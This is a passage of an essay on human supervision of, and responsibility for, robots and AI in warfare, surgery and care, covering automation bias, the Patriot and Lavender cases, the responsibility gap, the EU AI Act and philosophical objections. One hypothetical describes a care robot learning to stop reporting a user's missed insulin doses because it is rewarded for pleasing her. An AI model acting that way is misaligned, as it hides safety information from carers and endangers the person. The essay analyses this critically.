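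Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. In 1,000 homes, robots that each made three difficult decisions a day would make about three serious errors every day. A software update can also change the error rate, so developers cannot assume that old trial results apply to the new version. Some tests can be repeated fairly quickly. *Inspect Robots* (2026) is a toolkit for evaluating robots, and its developers used it to set up a small safety test and run it on a first model in under two days. But some errors take weeks to appear, as when a join in the bowel fails to heal or a resident stops confiding in her nurse, and testing for these cannot be sped up in the same way.

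## Human supervision and responsibility

Testing can't rule out every serious error, so the usual safeguard is to have a person approve what a machine proposes or watch what it does. For the decision to remain hers in practice, she needs the competence to judge the task, enough time to think, and some information that doesn't come from the machine she is checking. She also needs the authority to refuse, which is of little use if her superiors blame her for every refusal that turns out to be unnecessary. She must also have few enough cases to examine each one properly.

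### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired on 11 targets, two of which were friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Three airmen died, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

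The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the British inquiry into the first shooting. A symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radar missile was coming straight at them. They sent the signal used to identify friendly aircraft and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without warning its crew. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

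The crew was in the loop but had little information for checking the system's classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The system's criteria for this kind of missile were very broad because they were based on missile models from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. Training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

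*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the second shooting. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired immediately. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F-18 instead.

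The standby arrangement had given the officer authority to refuse, but he either didn't know or forgot what his order would do. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley, who had warned the Army about automatic mode as early as 1992, considers the recommendation unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The general who asked for Hawley's investigation described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very bad at this kind of monitoring, and that with a badly trained crew, the Army's system is in effect fully automatic.

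Some changes improved supervision. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new control, Weapon Safe, which prevents the system from firing until an operator explicitly consents. Trainers also began using incidents like those of 2003 and teaching crews how to question the system's classifications. But courses did not become much longer, and the Army kept moving operators to other jobs before they became experts. Similar mistakes recurred in later tests when events departed from the script.

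Explicit consent is also impractical when many ballistic missiles arrive at once. Hawley accepts that automatic mode is necessary in that situation, so people have to exercise their judgement before they switch it on.

Organisations can use similar technology very differently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, compares the US Army's Patriot system with the US Navy's Aegis. It lists training, procedures and policy among the influences on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The Navy makes mistakes too. In December 2024, one of its ships shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both pilots ejected safely.

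### Lavender and the 20-second check

The Patriot crews had little time because they thought a missile was approaching. An analyst choosing targets for later air strikes may have hours, unless there are too many targets.

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's army was using an AI program called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Democracy Now!, which interviewed the reporter, Yuval Abraham, puts the number marked at up to 37,000. According to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), officers early in the war did not have to check why the program had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One unnamed source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm it was a man. The reported error rate was 10% (Nover, *Israel's lethal AI*).

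If that rate applied to the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that a target is male would reveal hardly any of these mistakes, since most men in Gaza are not militants. One officer could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, or roughly a year for ten full-time analysts. A careful review was therefore possible in principle. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by a British defence think tank, argues that the army's use of AI has been more about speed than accuracy.

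The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian. It said the supposed system was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers could attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists. It also said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

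RUSI points out that outsiders cannot fully assess the reports unless the army gives them access to its systems. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require independent checks while its officers spend only 20 seconds on them. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* mentions an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence source said having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". Records of how long analysts took, which sources they opened and how many names they rejected would show much more about these checks than the directive does. If the program was wrong about one name in ten and analysts rejected almost none, they were missing most of its errors.

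Analysts who take their time still need reliable information. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concludes that four digital tools the Israeli army uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and approximations.

Lavender, as the reports describe it, is not an autonomous weapon, because people approve and carry out the strikes. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover it, and an army could claim that a 20-second check counts as "control and human judgement", the phrase used by the United Nations. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes two critics, Renic and Schwarz, who believe such systems are meant to increase the number of targets. If they are right, adding analysts would not solve the problem for long, since the army could use them to approve more strikes.

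### Doctors and wrong advice

Researchers can study automation bias more directly in medicine, because they can plant mistakes in a machine's advice and count how many doctors notice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several such experiments. In one, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, showing them suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

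| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right after a wrong suggestion. Real systems make far fewer errors than the one in the experiment, and no patient depended on the result. The experiment therefore shows that competent people can follow bad advice, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in a clinic.

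A machine can also mislead people by failing to mark something. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The study was small, but it suggests that people supervising a machine risk missing problems if they treat the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong.

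Training does not reliably prevent these mistakes. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately faulty advice from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received its normal advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the course reduced the effect. In another experiment, physicians did about equally badly whether they thought the wrong advice came from an AI or a human expert. A second doctor may therefore be a poor check if she sees the first doctor's answer before forming her own.

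People and AI can still do well together. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support also cut the reading workload by 44%, and the rate of cancers appearing between screenings was no worse. Sánchez suggests that this works because a radiologist can easily inspect the spot the software marks. Checking a complete diagnosis, by contrast, takes almost as much reasoning as making one.

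This explanation is only a hypothesis, but it fits a trial of 50 physicians working on difficult written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Human supervision can also make results worse when a doctor rejects good advice. Sánchez proposes that clinicians form their own view first and treat the machine's output as one more piece of evidence. This seems sensible, though nobody has shown how much it helps.

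### Losing the skill to take over

A competent supervisor may become less competent if a machine does most of the work. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* reports a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres. The study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. According to The Hospitalist, all the doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

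AI may not have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI, so the doctors may have been busier.

A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

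| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. But three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. The researchers also did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which doctors may be most likely to overlook when they stop searching carefully. The results may also differ because the Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it.

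AI might even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with it had better results afterwards, but the study included only six doctors. Loss of skill is therefore a reasonable worry, but it has not been established.

Losing skill is a greater worry with surgical robots. A surgeon using AI in a colonoscopy still handles the instrument, but a robot that did her routine operations would leave her out of practice for the hard ones. A hospital could reserve some routine operations for her and keep checking how well she does them.

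### Alarms and remote monitoring in care

Carers who supervise robots from a distance mostly respond to alerts, so the quality of their supervision depends on how accurate the alerts are. Sánchez gives the example of software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made the overall pattern hard to notice.

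Suppose the robots in a care home send three alerts a night for each of its 40 residents, and 12% of the alerts are real. The night carer receives 120 alerts, of which about 14 need her. If each takes five minutes to check, she needs ten hours, longer than an eight-hour shift. She will have to ignore some, and she may choose the wrong ones. Making the robots less sensitive would reduce her work, but they would also miss some of the 14 real alerts.

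People living at home often have a pendant with an alarm button. For *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor, and summoning help* (2008), Fleming and Brayne followed people over 90 for a year. Of the 66 who fell, 20 lay on the floor for an hour or more, and in most of these long waits nobody used the alarm, even though alarms were widely available. Some people weren't wearing the pendant or couldn't work it, while others decided not to call. A robot that detected falls and called for help automatically would help those who couldn't use the alarm, but it would override the choice of those who decided not to.

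Better detection does not guarantee better results either. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* (Steventon et al., 2013) reports a randomised trial of home sensors and alarms among about 2,600 people in England. The equipment did not significantly reduce hospital admissions over a year. The trial measured how much care people used, so it doesn't show whether help reached them sooner. To supervise robots well, a care provider would have to record how quickly someone responds, limit how many residents one carer watches, and have the robot call a second person when the first doesn't answer.

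### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Supervision sometimes fails, and then people want to know who is responsible. In his essay *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow argues that for some machines the answer may be nobody. He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms and want to surrender. If a person had done this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow thinks that fighting a war justly requires being able to hold someone responsible for such deaths, and that with this weapon it would be unfair to blame anyone. His argument depends on three conditions:

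- The makers could not predict or control this particular act, and they told the army about the machine's limits.
- The commander sent the weapon out but did not determine which targets it would choose.
- The machine cannot be responsible either, because punishment makes no sense for something that cannot suffer.

Sparrow compares a weapon's makers to parents, who are not responsible for everything their children do after leaving home. He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape other people's control but not independent enough to be held responsible for what he does.

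Present robots all meet the condition about punishment, so whether there is a gap depends on the makers and users. The Patriot shootings do not meet the condition about prediction, because Hawley had described the danger 11 years earlier. They were closer to the opposite of a gap, since many people had contributed and the board recommended punishing an officer near the end of the chain. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes a similar pattern after the warship USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

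Sparrow's conditions fit better if a weapon has learned to recognise targets and makes a mistake that careful testing gave no reason to expect. But if the commander knew that the weapon sometimes fails unpredictably and released it near a village anyway, he is responsible for taking that risk, although he did not choose the victim. The responsibility gap is widest when he had good reason to think the area was empty and the weapon reliable.

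The responsibility gap is usually smaller with a care robot. A robot might learn that a woman dislikes having her missed doses reported and stop reporting them, even when she misses her insulin. Nobody programmed it to do this, but a competent designer could have predicted that a robot rewarded for pleasing its user would stop reporting her missed doses. The designer could also have prevented the robot from learning to stop insulin reports. If her son had switched off the reports, he would share the responsibility.

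Suppose a surgical robot cuts a patient's bile duct, which runs in an unusual place, before the surgeon can react. The surgeon is not to blame for failing to stop a movement that took half a second. But the makers knew that their training recordings could not include every anatomy, and the hospital chose to let the robot cut without pausing for approval. If both had taken reasonable precautions and the patient had accepted the remaining risk, there might be nobody to blame, as is already true of some complications in human surgery. Sparrow could reply that a complication is bad luck, whereas the robot selected the wrong tube. But if a careful surgeon could have made the same mistake, the patient's position is not very different.

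### Accepting, sharing and paying for responsibility

One reply to Sparrow is that a person can accept responsibility in advance. A commander could agree to answer for whatever the weapon does, much as a ship's captain answers for a collision that happens while he is asleep. This would give him a strong reason to ask about error rates before launch. The arrangement is fair only if he can get honest answers and is free to refuse. A junior officer who has to sign a form to keep her job has not really accepted responsibility, and her signature mainly protects the people above her.

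Responsibility can also be shared. Hawley's team traced the Patriot crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years before. This is more accurate than blaming one officer, but it can leave each person feeling too little responsibility to change anything. Sharing works better if named people take on specific duties beforehand. For instance, an engineer could answer for the threshold at which a robot reports a missed dose, and a manager for the number of residents the night carer watches.

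Under strict liability, a company must pay for certain harms even if it was not careless. The patient with the damaged duct could then get money for further surgery without proving that an engineer had made a mistake, and the company would have a financial reason to prevent the next injury. That may be most of what she needs. But strict liability does not answer Sparrow's question of whom we could justly blame for killing people, and a payment would not help the surrendering soldiers killed in his example.

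### Meaningful human control as tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for judging whether people are in control, neither of which depends on how often they press a button.

*Tracking* requires the system to adjust its behaviour to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

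The F-18 shooting clearly failed the tracking condition. The officer wanted the launchers prepared so that he could decide later, but his order allowed the system to fire. The system also responded to a missile that did not exist. Tracing is harder to assess. The officer apparently did not understand what his order would do, at least at that moment. His superiors could have understood it, since Hawley had warned the Army, so they may have met the condition. On this account, the Army had to change how an operator's order led to a launch, which Weapon Safe did, and train officers to understand that process, neither of which a reprimand for one man would have achieved.

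According to the theory, an interceptor in automatic mode could be under meaningful human control without a person approving every shot, provided that it reliably fired only at what its crew had good reason to destroy and that someone understood when it would fail. A person who clicks "approve" every 20 seconds may have less control than that crew.

Both conditions come in degrees, however, and the theory doesn't specify how much tracking is enough or whose reasons count. For example, a care robot that reports a man's missed tablets to his daughter tracks her reasons very well but doesn't track his.

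### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, reject its output and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties cover two of the conditions for real supervision, competence and authority. But the Act sets no general minimum time per decision and no maximum number of cases per person, so a hospital could appoint a well-trained supervisor and still give her more cases than she can check properly.

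The duties are also not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency triage of patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as many medical devices. A robot that only reminds people to drink may not count as high-risk. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not apply to weapons.

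After an injury, liability law matters more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people harmed by digital products often struggle to identify the responsible company, prove what it did and find a court that will hear the case. A new EU directive should make such claims easier. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A court may presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company could still argue that its care robot worked properly and that the family chose dangerous settings.

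Doctors' liability depends on a different standard, which is whether they departed from customary care. Sánchez notes that using AI is not yet customary, and that doctors are not yet negligent if they don't use it. A doctor might therefore be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for ignoring a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Daniel Sokol, who reported this in September 2026, advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a machine's recommendation, and not to give "the system said so" as the reason. These records would also show a hospital whether its doctors ever disagree with the machine.

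In war, command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable if they knew, or should have known, that their forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The rule applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, which a robot cannot do because it has no criminal intent. Prosecutors would therefore usually have to charge the commander with the attack itself. This would be possible if he knowingly sent the weapon against civilians, but much harder if he was only careless about the risk that it would misidentify a target. Additional Protocol I also makes states liable to pay compensation for violations by their armed forces, but it does not provide a court where victims can claim it.

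## Objections that remain when the machine performs well

Some philosophers would object to letting a weapon choose whom to kill even if it told soldiers from civilians more reliably than any soldier does, its army had tested it thoroughly, and a commander answered for its mistakes. They object to what the machine is, so fewer errors would not satisfy them. They developed most of their arguments with weapons in mind, but some also apply to a robot that decides whether to report a missed dose, or to software that allocates the last intensive-care bed.

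### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, looked for objections that would hold even if the machine performed well. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), they thought earlier critics had relied too much on the shortcomings of present technology. Their first argument is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules for a machine to follow. That argument would lose most of its force if a machine judged well anyway, so their second argument matters more here.

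Purves and colleagues imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When a neighbouring country populated mostly by that group invades his own, he enlists, obeys the laws of war and kills many enemy soldiers, all of them lawful targets. Most people feel that something is wrong with what he does, although a good soldier in his place would have shot the same men. Purves and colleagues conclude that killing rightly in war requires the right intention as well as the right target. They think a machine can't meet this requirement, because acting for a reason takes beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to regard something as counting in favour of an act, and machines have neither.

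A machine is more like a sociopathic soldier, who may follow every rule without hating the enemy or caring about him. Armies can't screen out every sociopath, but Purves and colleagues think a policy of recruiting large numbers of them would be much worse. The comparison extends to machines because using them to kill would also be a policy.

One reply to this objection is that a machine can't act for the wrong reasons either. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that a weapon incapable of bad motives is morally preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act well but may not. On this view, motives are a reason to prefer human soldiers only if those soldiers are ideal. The Iraq survey that Arkin cites shows how far real troops can fall short of that ideal. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also rejects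 the objection as unsound.

Young's reply is convincing when the machine would replace the racist, as almost anyone would want, but less so when it would replace the conscientious soldier, who acts for a good reason while the machine acts for none. The strength of the reply therefore depends largely on how many soldiers are conscientious, which is partly an empirical question.

Purves and colleagues call their objection a strong reason against these weapons, but one that other considerations could outweigh, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. This is in effect a stricter test than Arkin's. A weapon only slightly better than soldiers at sparing civilians would pass his test but might fail theirs. They don't specify how much better it would have to be.

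Motives matter much less when a robot places a suture or brings a glass of water. If a surgeon closes a wound well only to impress a colleague, the patient has little to complain about. But some acts of care are worth less without the right motive. A resident who learned that a nurse listened to her stories only because the manager timed the conversations would probably feel she had lost something, and a robot would have no better motive for listening.

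When software allocates the last intensive-care bed, the relevant reasons could be those of the people who wrote the rule it applies. If a hospital gives priority to the patients who would benefit most in order to save as many as it can, software that applies this rule carries out a decision made for a good reason. This defence is weaker when the software has learned its own ranking and nobody at the hospital can explain why one patient was ranked above another.

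### What soldiers and patients have agreed to

Two of the same philosophers later looked for a better explanation of why killing by machine seems wrong. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, begins with the traditional view that soldiers on both sides may kill each other without wronging each other, as long as they follow the rules. The paper explains this as an exchange. Everyone has a duty to support just institutions, it argues, including foreign ones, and armies protect people's rights, so soldiers on each side give up their claim not to be attacked by enemy soldiers doing the same job.

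A soldier gives up his claim not to be killed only to other people, because a permission to kill makes sense only for someone who also has duties and can decide not to use it. That person must understand what a life is worth, and Skerker and colleagues think this requires having projects of their own and knowing that they will die. A machine might follow every rule of war without understanding them as moral rules, just as it might follow rules for matching shirts and ties without understanding those.

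An officer can't avoid this objection by transferring his own permission to the machine. Similarly, a client who lets an accountant see her papers hasn't agreed to let him send them to another firm, and an executive can't delegate a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. On this account, a soldier wounded by an autonomous weapon can reasonably resent the officer who sent it, though he would have no grounds for resentment if a human enemy had wounded him.

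None of this is consent in the ordinary sense. Skerker and colleagues say that soldiers can be "modeled as" giving up their claims, and they defer the question of conscripts. On their account, civilians accept at most the risk of dying in an attack that a person has judged proportionate. So nobody whom an autonomous weapon might kill has agreed to it, even hypothetically.

The accountant example also suggests a weakness in the argument. If the client had agreed to the second firm, she could hardly complain about it. Two countries could likewise announce that their soldiers accept attack by autonomous weapons on equal terms. Skerker and colleagues would answer that a machine cannot receive such permission. But the soldiers might instead permit the enemy officer to use the machine, and the argument would then depend on whether the officer or the machine does the killing.

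In surgery, patients give this kind of permission. A patient who understands and agrees that a robot will stitch her bowel is allowing her surgeon to use a machine, not ceding a right to it, and the surgeon remains answerable to her. Her consent also weakens the argument about motives, since she can decide that she cares about how well the bowel is joined and not about what the robot feels. But her agreement to the stitching doesn't cover unexpected findings, such as a tumour.

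Consent to care robots falls between the consent of surgical patients and that of soldiers. A man who accepts a robot that may call his doctor can hardly object in principle when it does, but he may still withdraw his permission. When a machine allocates the last hospital bed, the patient who is refused it hasn't agreed to anything. At most, she might have accepted the hospital's rule beforehand, when she didn't know whether it would help or harm her. That is closer to the hypothetical agreement of soldiers than to a surgical patient's signed consent.

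### Missiles and mines

Armies already kill at great distances with machines, so anyone who objects to autonomous weapons has to explain what is different about them. Skerker and colleagues answer that the soldier does the targeting, not the gun. A missile officer on a submarine will never see the people he kills, but he too decides to attack them, and he can understand how serious that decision is.

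An ordinary landmine is a harder case, because whoever lays it does not know who will step on it. Purves and colleagues discuss a mine with sensors that let it spare civilians. They accept that this mine is open to a moral objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary one, because only the mine with sensors selects whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. But they would weigh this objection against the civilians spared, and they regard the mine's better discrimination as a moral improvement.

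The table compares their argument with a simpler demand: that someone must recognise the victim as a human being before killing him.

| Weapon | What determines who dies | Does the argument about reasons apply? | Does it meet the demand for recognition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine missile | An officer's choice of target | No | Partly: the officer knows that people are there, but not who they are |
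| Ordinary landmine | Who steps on it | No: the mine chooses nobody | No |
| Mine that spares civilians | The mine's software | Yes | No |
| Drone that searches an area for tanks | The drone's software | Yes, if there is a crew | No: the drone recognises a vehicle |
| Missile interceptor | What the system takes for a missile | Not if it hits a missile | Not needed unless it hits an aircraft |

The argument about reasons separates autonomous weapons from older ones, but it oddly implies that making a mine more discriminating creates a new objection to it. Skerker and colleagues get a similar result. They grant that an unsophisticated autonomous weapon is merely a means by which a soldier kills, so their objection covers only weapons sophisticated enough to do the targeting themselves, which present weapons may not be. A crude weapon would still be open to the older objection that it hits the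 wrong people.

The demand for recognition avoids this oddity because it applies to the ordinary mine as well. Some people would welcome that, since many states have banned anti-personnel mines under a 1997 treaty. But the demand would also count against shelling a map square from thirty kilometres away, which armies regard as normal. Someone who accepts the shelling needs a further reason to reject the drone.

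### Dignity

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy. He thinks respect in war requires some relationship between the attacker and the person killed, even if the attacker only recognises him as a combatant who may lawfully be killed. When a robot selects the target, nobody has this relationship with him. Sparrow concedes that the argument is strongest if the robot does the killing. If the robot is only a tool, its commander may have the relationship, as a submarine officer does.

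Skerker and colleagues also argue that a machine with nothing to lose can count deaths but can't understand why they are bad. In their account, people learn how much a life matters from living one, including the effort they put into their plans, the pain of failing and the knowledge that they will die. They can then see that a stranger's life matters to him in the same way.

Amanda Sharkey, who has criticised care robots as well as weapons, doubts that campaigners should rest their case on dignity. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), she accepts that these weapons offend against dignity in several ways. But she argues that other weapons and technologies do too, and that the word has so many meanings that people debating it can easily misunderstand each other. She recommends combining several kinds of objection, including doubts about whether the weapons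 can comply with the law and fears that they will make wars more likely.

In *Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care*, Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen (2019) distinguish two senses of dignity. The first is a moral standing that every person has and nobody can lose. The second comes in degrees and depends on how well people's conduct and living conditions match that standing. A robot can damage only the second. A robot that is not a moral agent has no duties to break, just as a falling tree that injures someone does not insult him. But Laitinen and colleagues argue that the people who make robots ought to build them to protect vulnerable people, support their choices, and support them as beings who think and feel.

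Dignity is easier to apply to care when it is divided into three demands: meeting a person's physical needs, respecting her choices and taking an interest in what she thinks. A robot that lifts a woman gently meets the first. If it also accepts that she wants to stay in bed, it meets the second. It has more trouble with the third, because it can only imitate interest. Human carers can also fail in all three respects, for example when a hurried carer washes someone while talking to a colleague over her head. Some people may find it less embarrassing to be washed by a machine. For an unconscious surgical patient, dignity depends mostly on the people in the room, whether a surgeon or a robot holds the needle.

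Another reply is that victims care much more about whether they are harmed than about who or what harms them. For example, a soldier who wants to surrender would probably rather face a machine that shoots surrendering men 2% of the time than a frightened nineteen-year-old who does so 3% of the time. Skerker and colleagues note that one could even call such a weapon highly respectful, because it better protects people who have stopped fighting.

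The reply shows that dignity is not victims' only concern, or usually their main one, but not that they are indifferent to it. The same soldier might choose the machine for its lower error rate and still resent that his enemy let it decide.

### Morality between people who answer to each other

A further argument, which goes back to Kant, is that morality is something people do with each other. They make claims on each other, give reasons, apologise and forgive, and they can do so because each recognises the other as someone who could have chosen differently. Stephen Darwall calls such claims "second-personal" because one person addresses them to another. A machine can't take part, so handing it a moral decision removes the affected person from the practice. On this view, that would be wrong even if it happened only once and the decision was correct.

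The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests a way to include machines partly in the practice of blame. Military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so a useful one should recognise when people blame it and respond appropriately. Similarly, a care robot might work out from a resident's anger that it had reported something she wanted kept private, explain why it had done so, and behave differently next time. That would be useful, but correcting its behaviour is less than admitting that it had wronged her, and she might reasonably want that admission from somebody.

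A better reply is that someone else can answer for the machine. If a surgical robot places a stitch badly, the surgeon can explain what happened and apologise, so the patient has lost nothing that a surgeon with an ordinary needle could have given her. The relatives of a patient who did not get the last bed can demand an explanation from the hospital, and a published rule might even give them a clearer one than an exhausted doctor's impression would. *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (Jenkins and Purves, 2016) mentions the common worry that robots lack the empathy people need for moral decisions, including those about how to distribute benefits and burdens. But empathy can mislead a doctor who is allocating the last bed, because she may feel it more strongly for the patient she has already met.

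The reply does not help someone killed by a weapon, who can't ask for reasons and whose family will rarely get an explanation from the enemy. The same is true of most people killed by humans in war, so the argument counts against much of modern warfare and not especially against machines. It is stronger where a machine replaces a person who would have explained her decisions, as in a care home.

Close relationships limit delegation further. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, and who first checks whether his moral principles allow him to prefer his wife. Williams thought the man had "one thought too many". A daughter who asked software to rank her father's loneliness against her other appointments would have the same problem, however good the ranking was, since her father wants her to come because she thought of him.

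### Losing moral skill

People learn to make moral decisions by making them. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, warned in 2015 that people may lose this ability if machines make too many of these decisions for them. A nurse, for example, learns from hundreds of refusals to tell whether a patient who says no means it or is frightened. If a robot handles the refusals, she will have less practice when a difficult one reaches her. She would also supervise the robot less well, because she would be less able to tell when it had misjudged a patient.

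Formosa and Ryan accept the worry that people will lose practice in making moral decisions as a reason for care in choosing what to delegate, but not as a reason to avoid moral machines altogether. One machine in a laboratory deprives nobody of practice, and even if machines became common, people would still deal with family and friends and could explore moral problems through novels or video games. They also think it would be "morally perverse" to refuse a better decision-maker just so that people could keep making worse decisions.

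That last point is convincing when the stakes are high. Nobody should die in intensive care so that a doctor can practise triage. But hospitals already let trainees operate under supervision, although an experienced surgeon might do slightly better, because future patients will need surgeons too. A care home could likewise let its nurses handle some refusals of medication for the sake of the residents they will look after later, though this is easier to justify when a resident refuses a painkiller than when a resident refuses insulin.

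It is hard to know how large the danger is. The studies of doctors who used AI in colonoscopy measured clinical skill, and their results conflicted. Moral skill would be harder to measure, because no later test shows whether a nurse should have accepted a refusal. In surgery the danger is probably small as long as the robot only stitches, since the moral part of the surgeon's work is talking to the patient and deciding what to do about surprises.

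In war, the skill at risk is restraint. An officer who has never had to decide whether an attack was worth the civilian deaths would be poorly prepared to set limits for a machine that attacks by itself. But such decisions can damage the people who make them. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) opposes a ban, at least for now, partly because autonomous weapons could spare soldiers psychological harm. Purves and colleagues admit that a machine would not suffer in this way, but conclude that society should take more care over which people it asks to make these choices. Skerker and colleagues think the capacity to suffer over a killing is part of what qualifies a person to decide whether to kill.

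### What people's aversion can establish

Many people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of this reaction. In the first six, participants were averse to letting machines make such decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. The aversion was linked to the belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. It appeared even when the decision turned out well, so bad results alone can't explain it.

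In their last three studies, Bigman and Gray each time tested one way to reduce the aversion: limiting the machine to advising a person, making it seem more capable of experience, or making it seem more expert. Some of these changes helped, but Bigman and Gray found the aversion difficult to eliminate.

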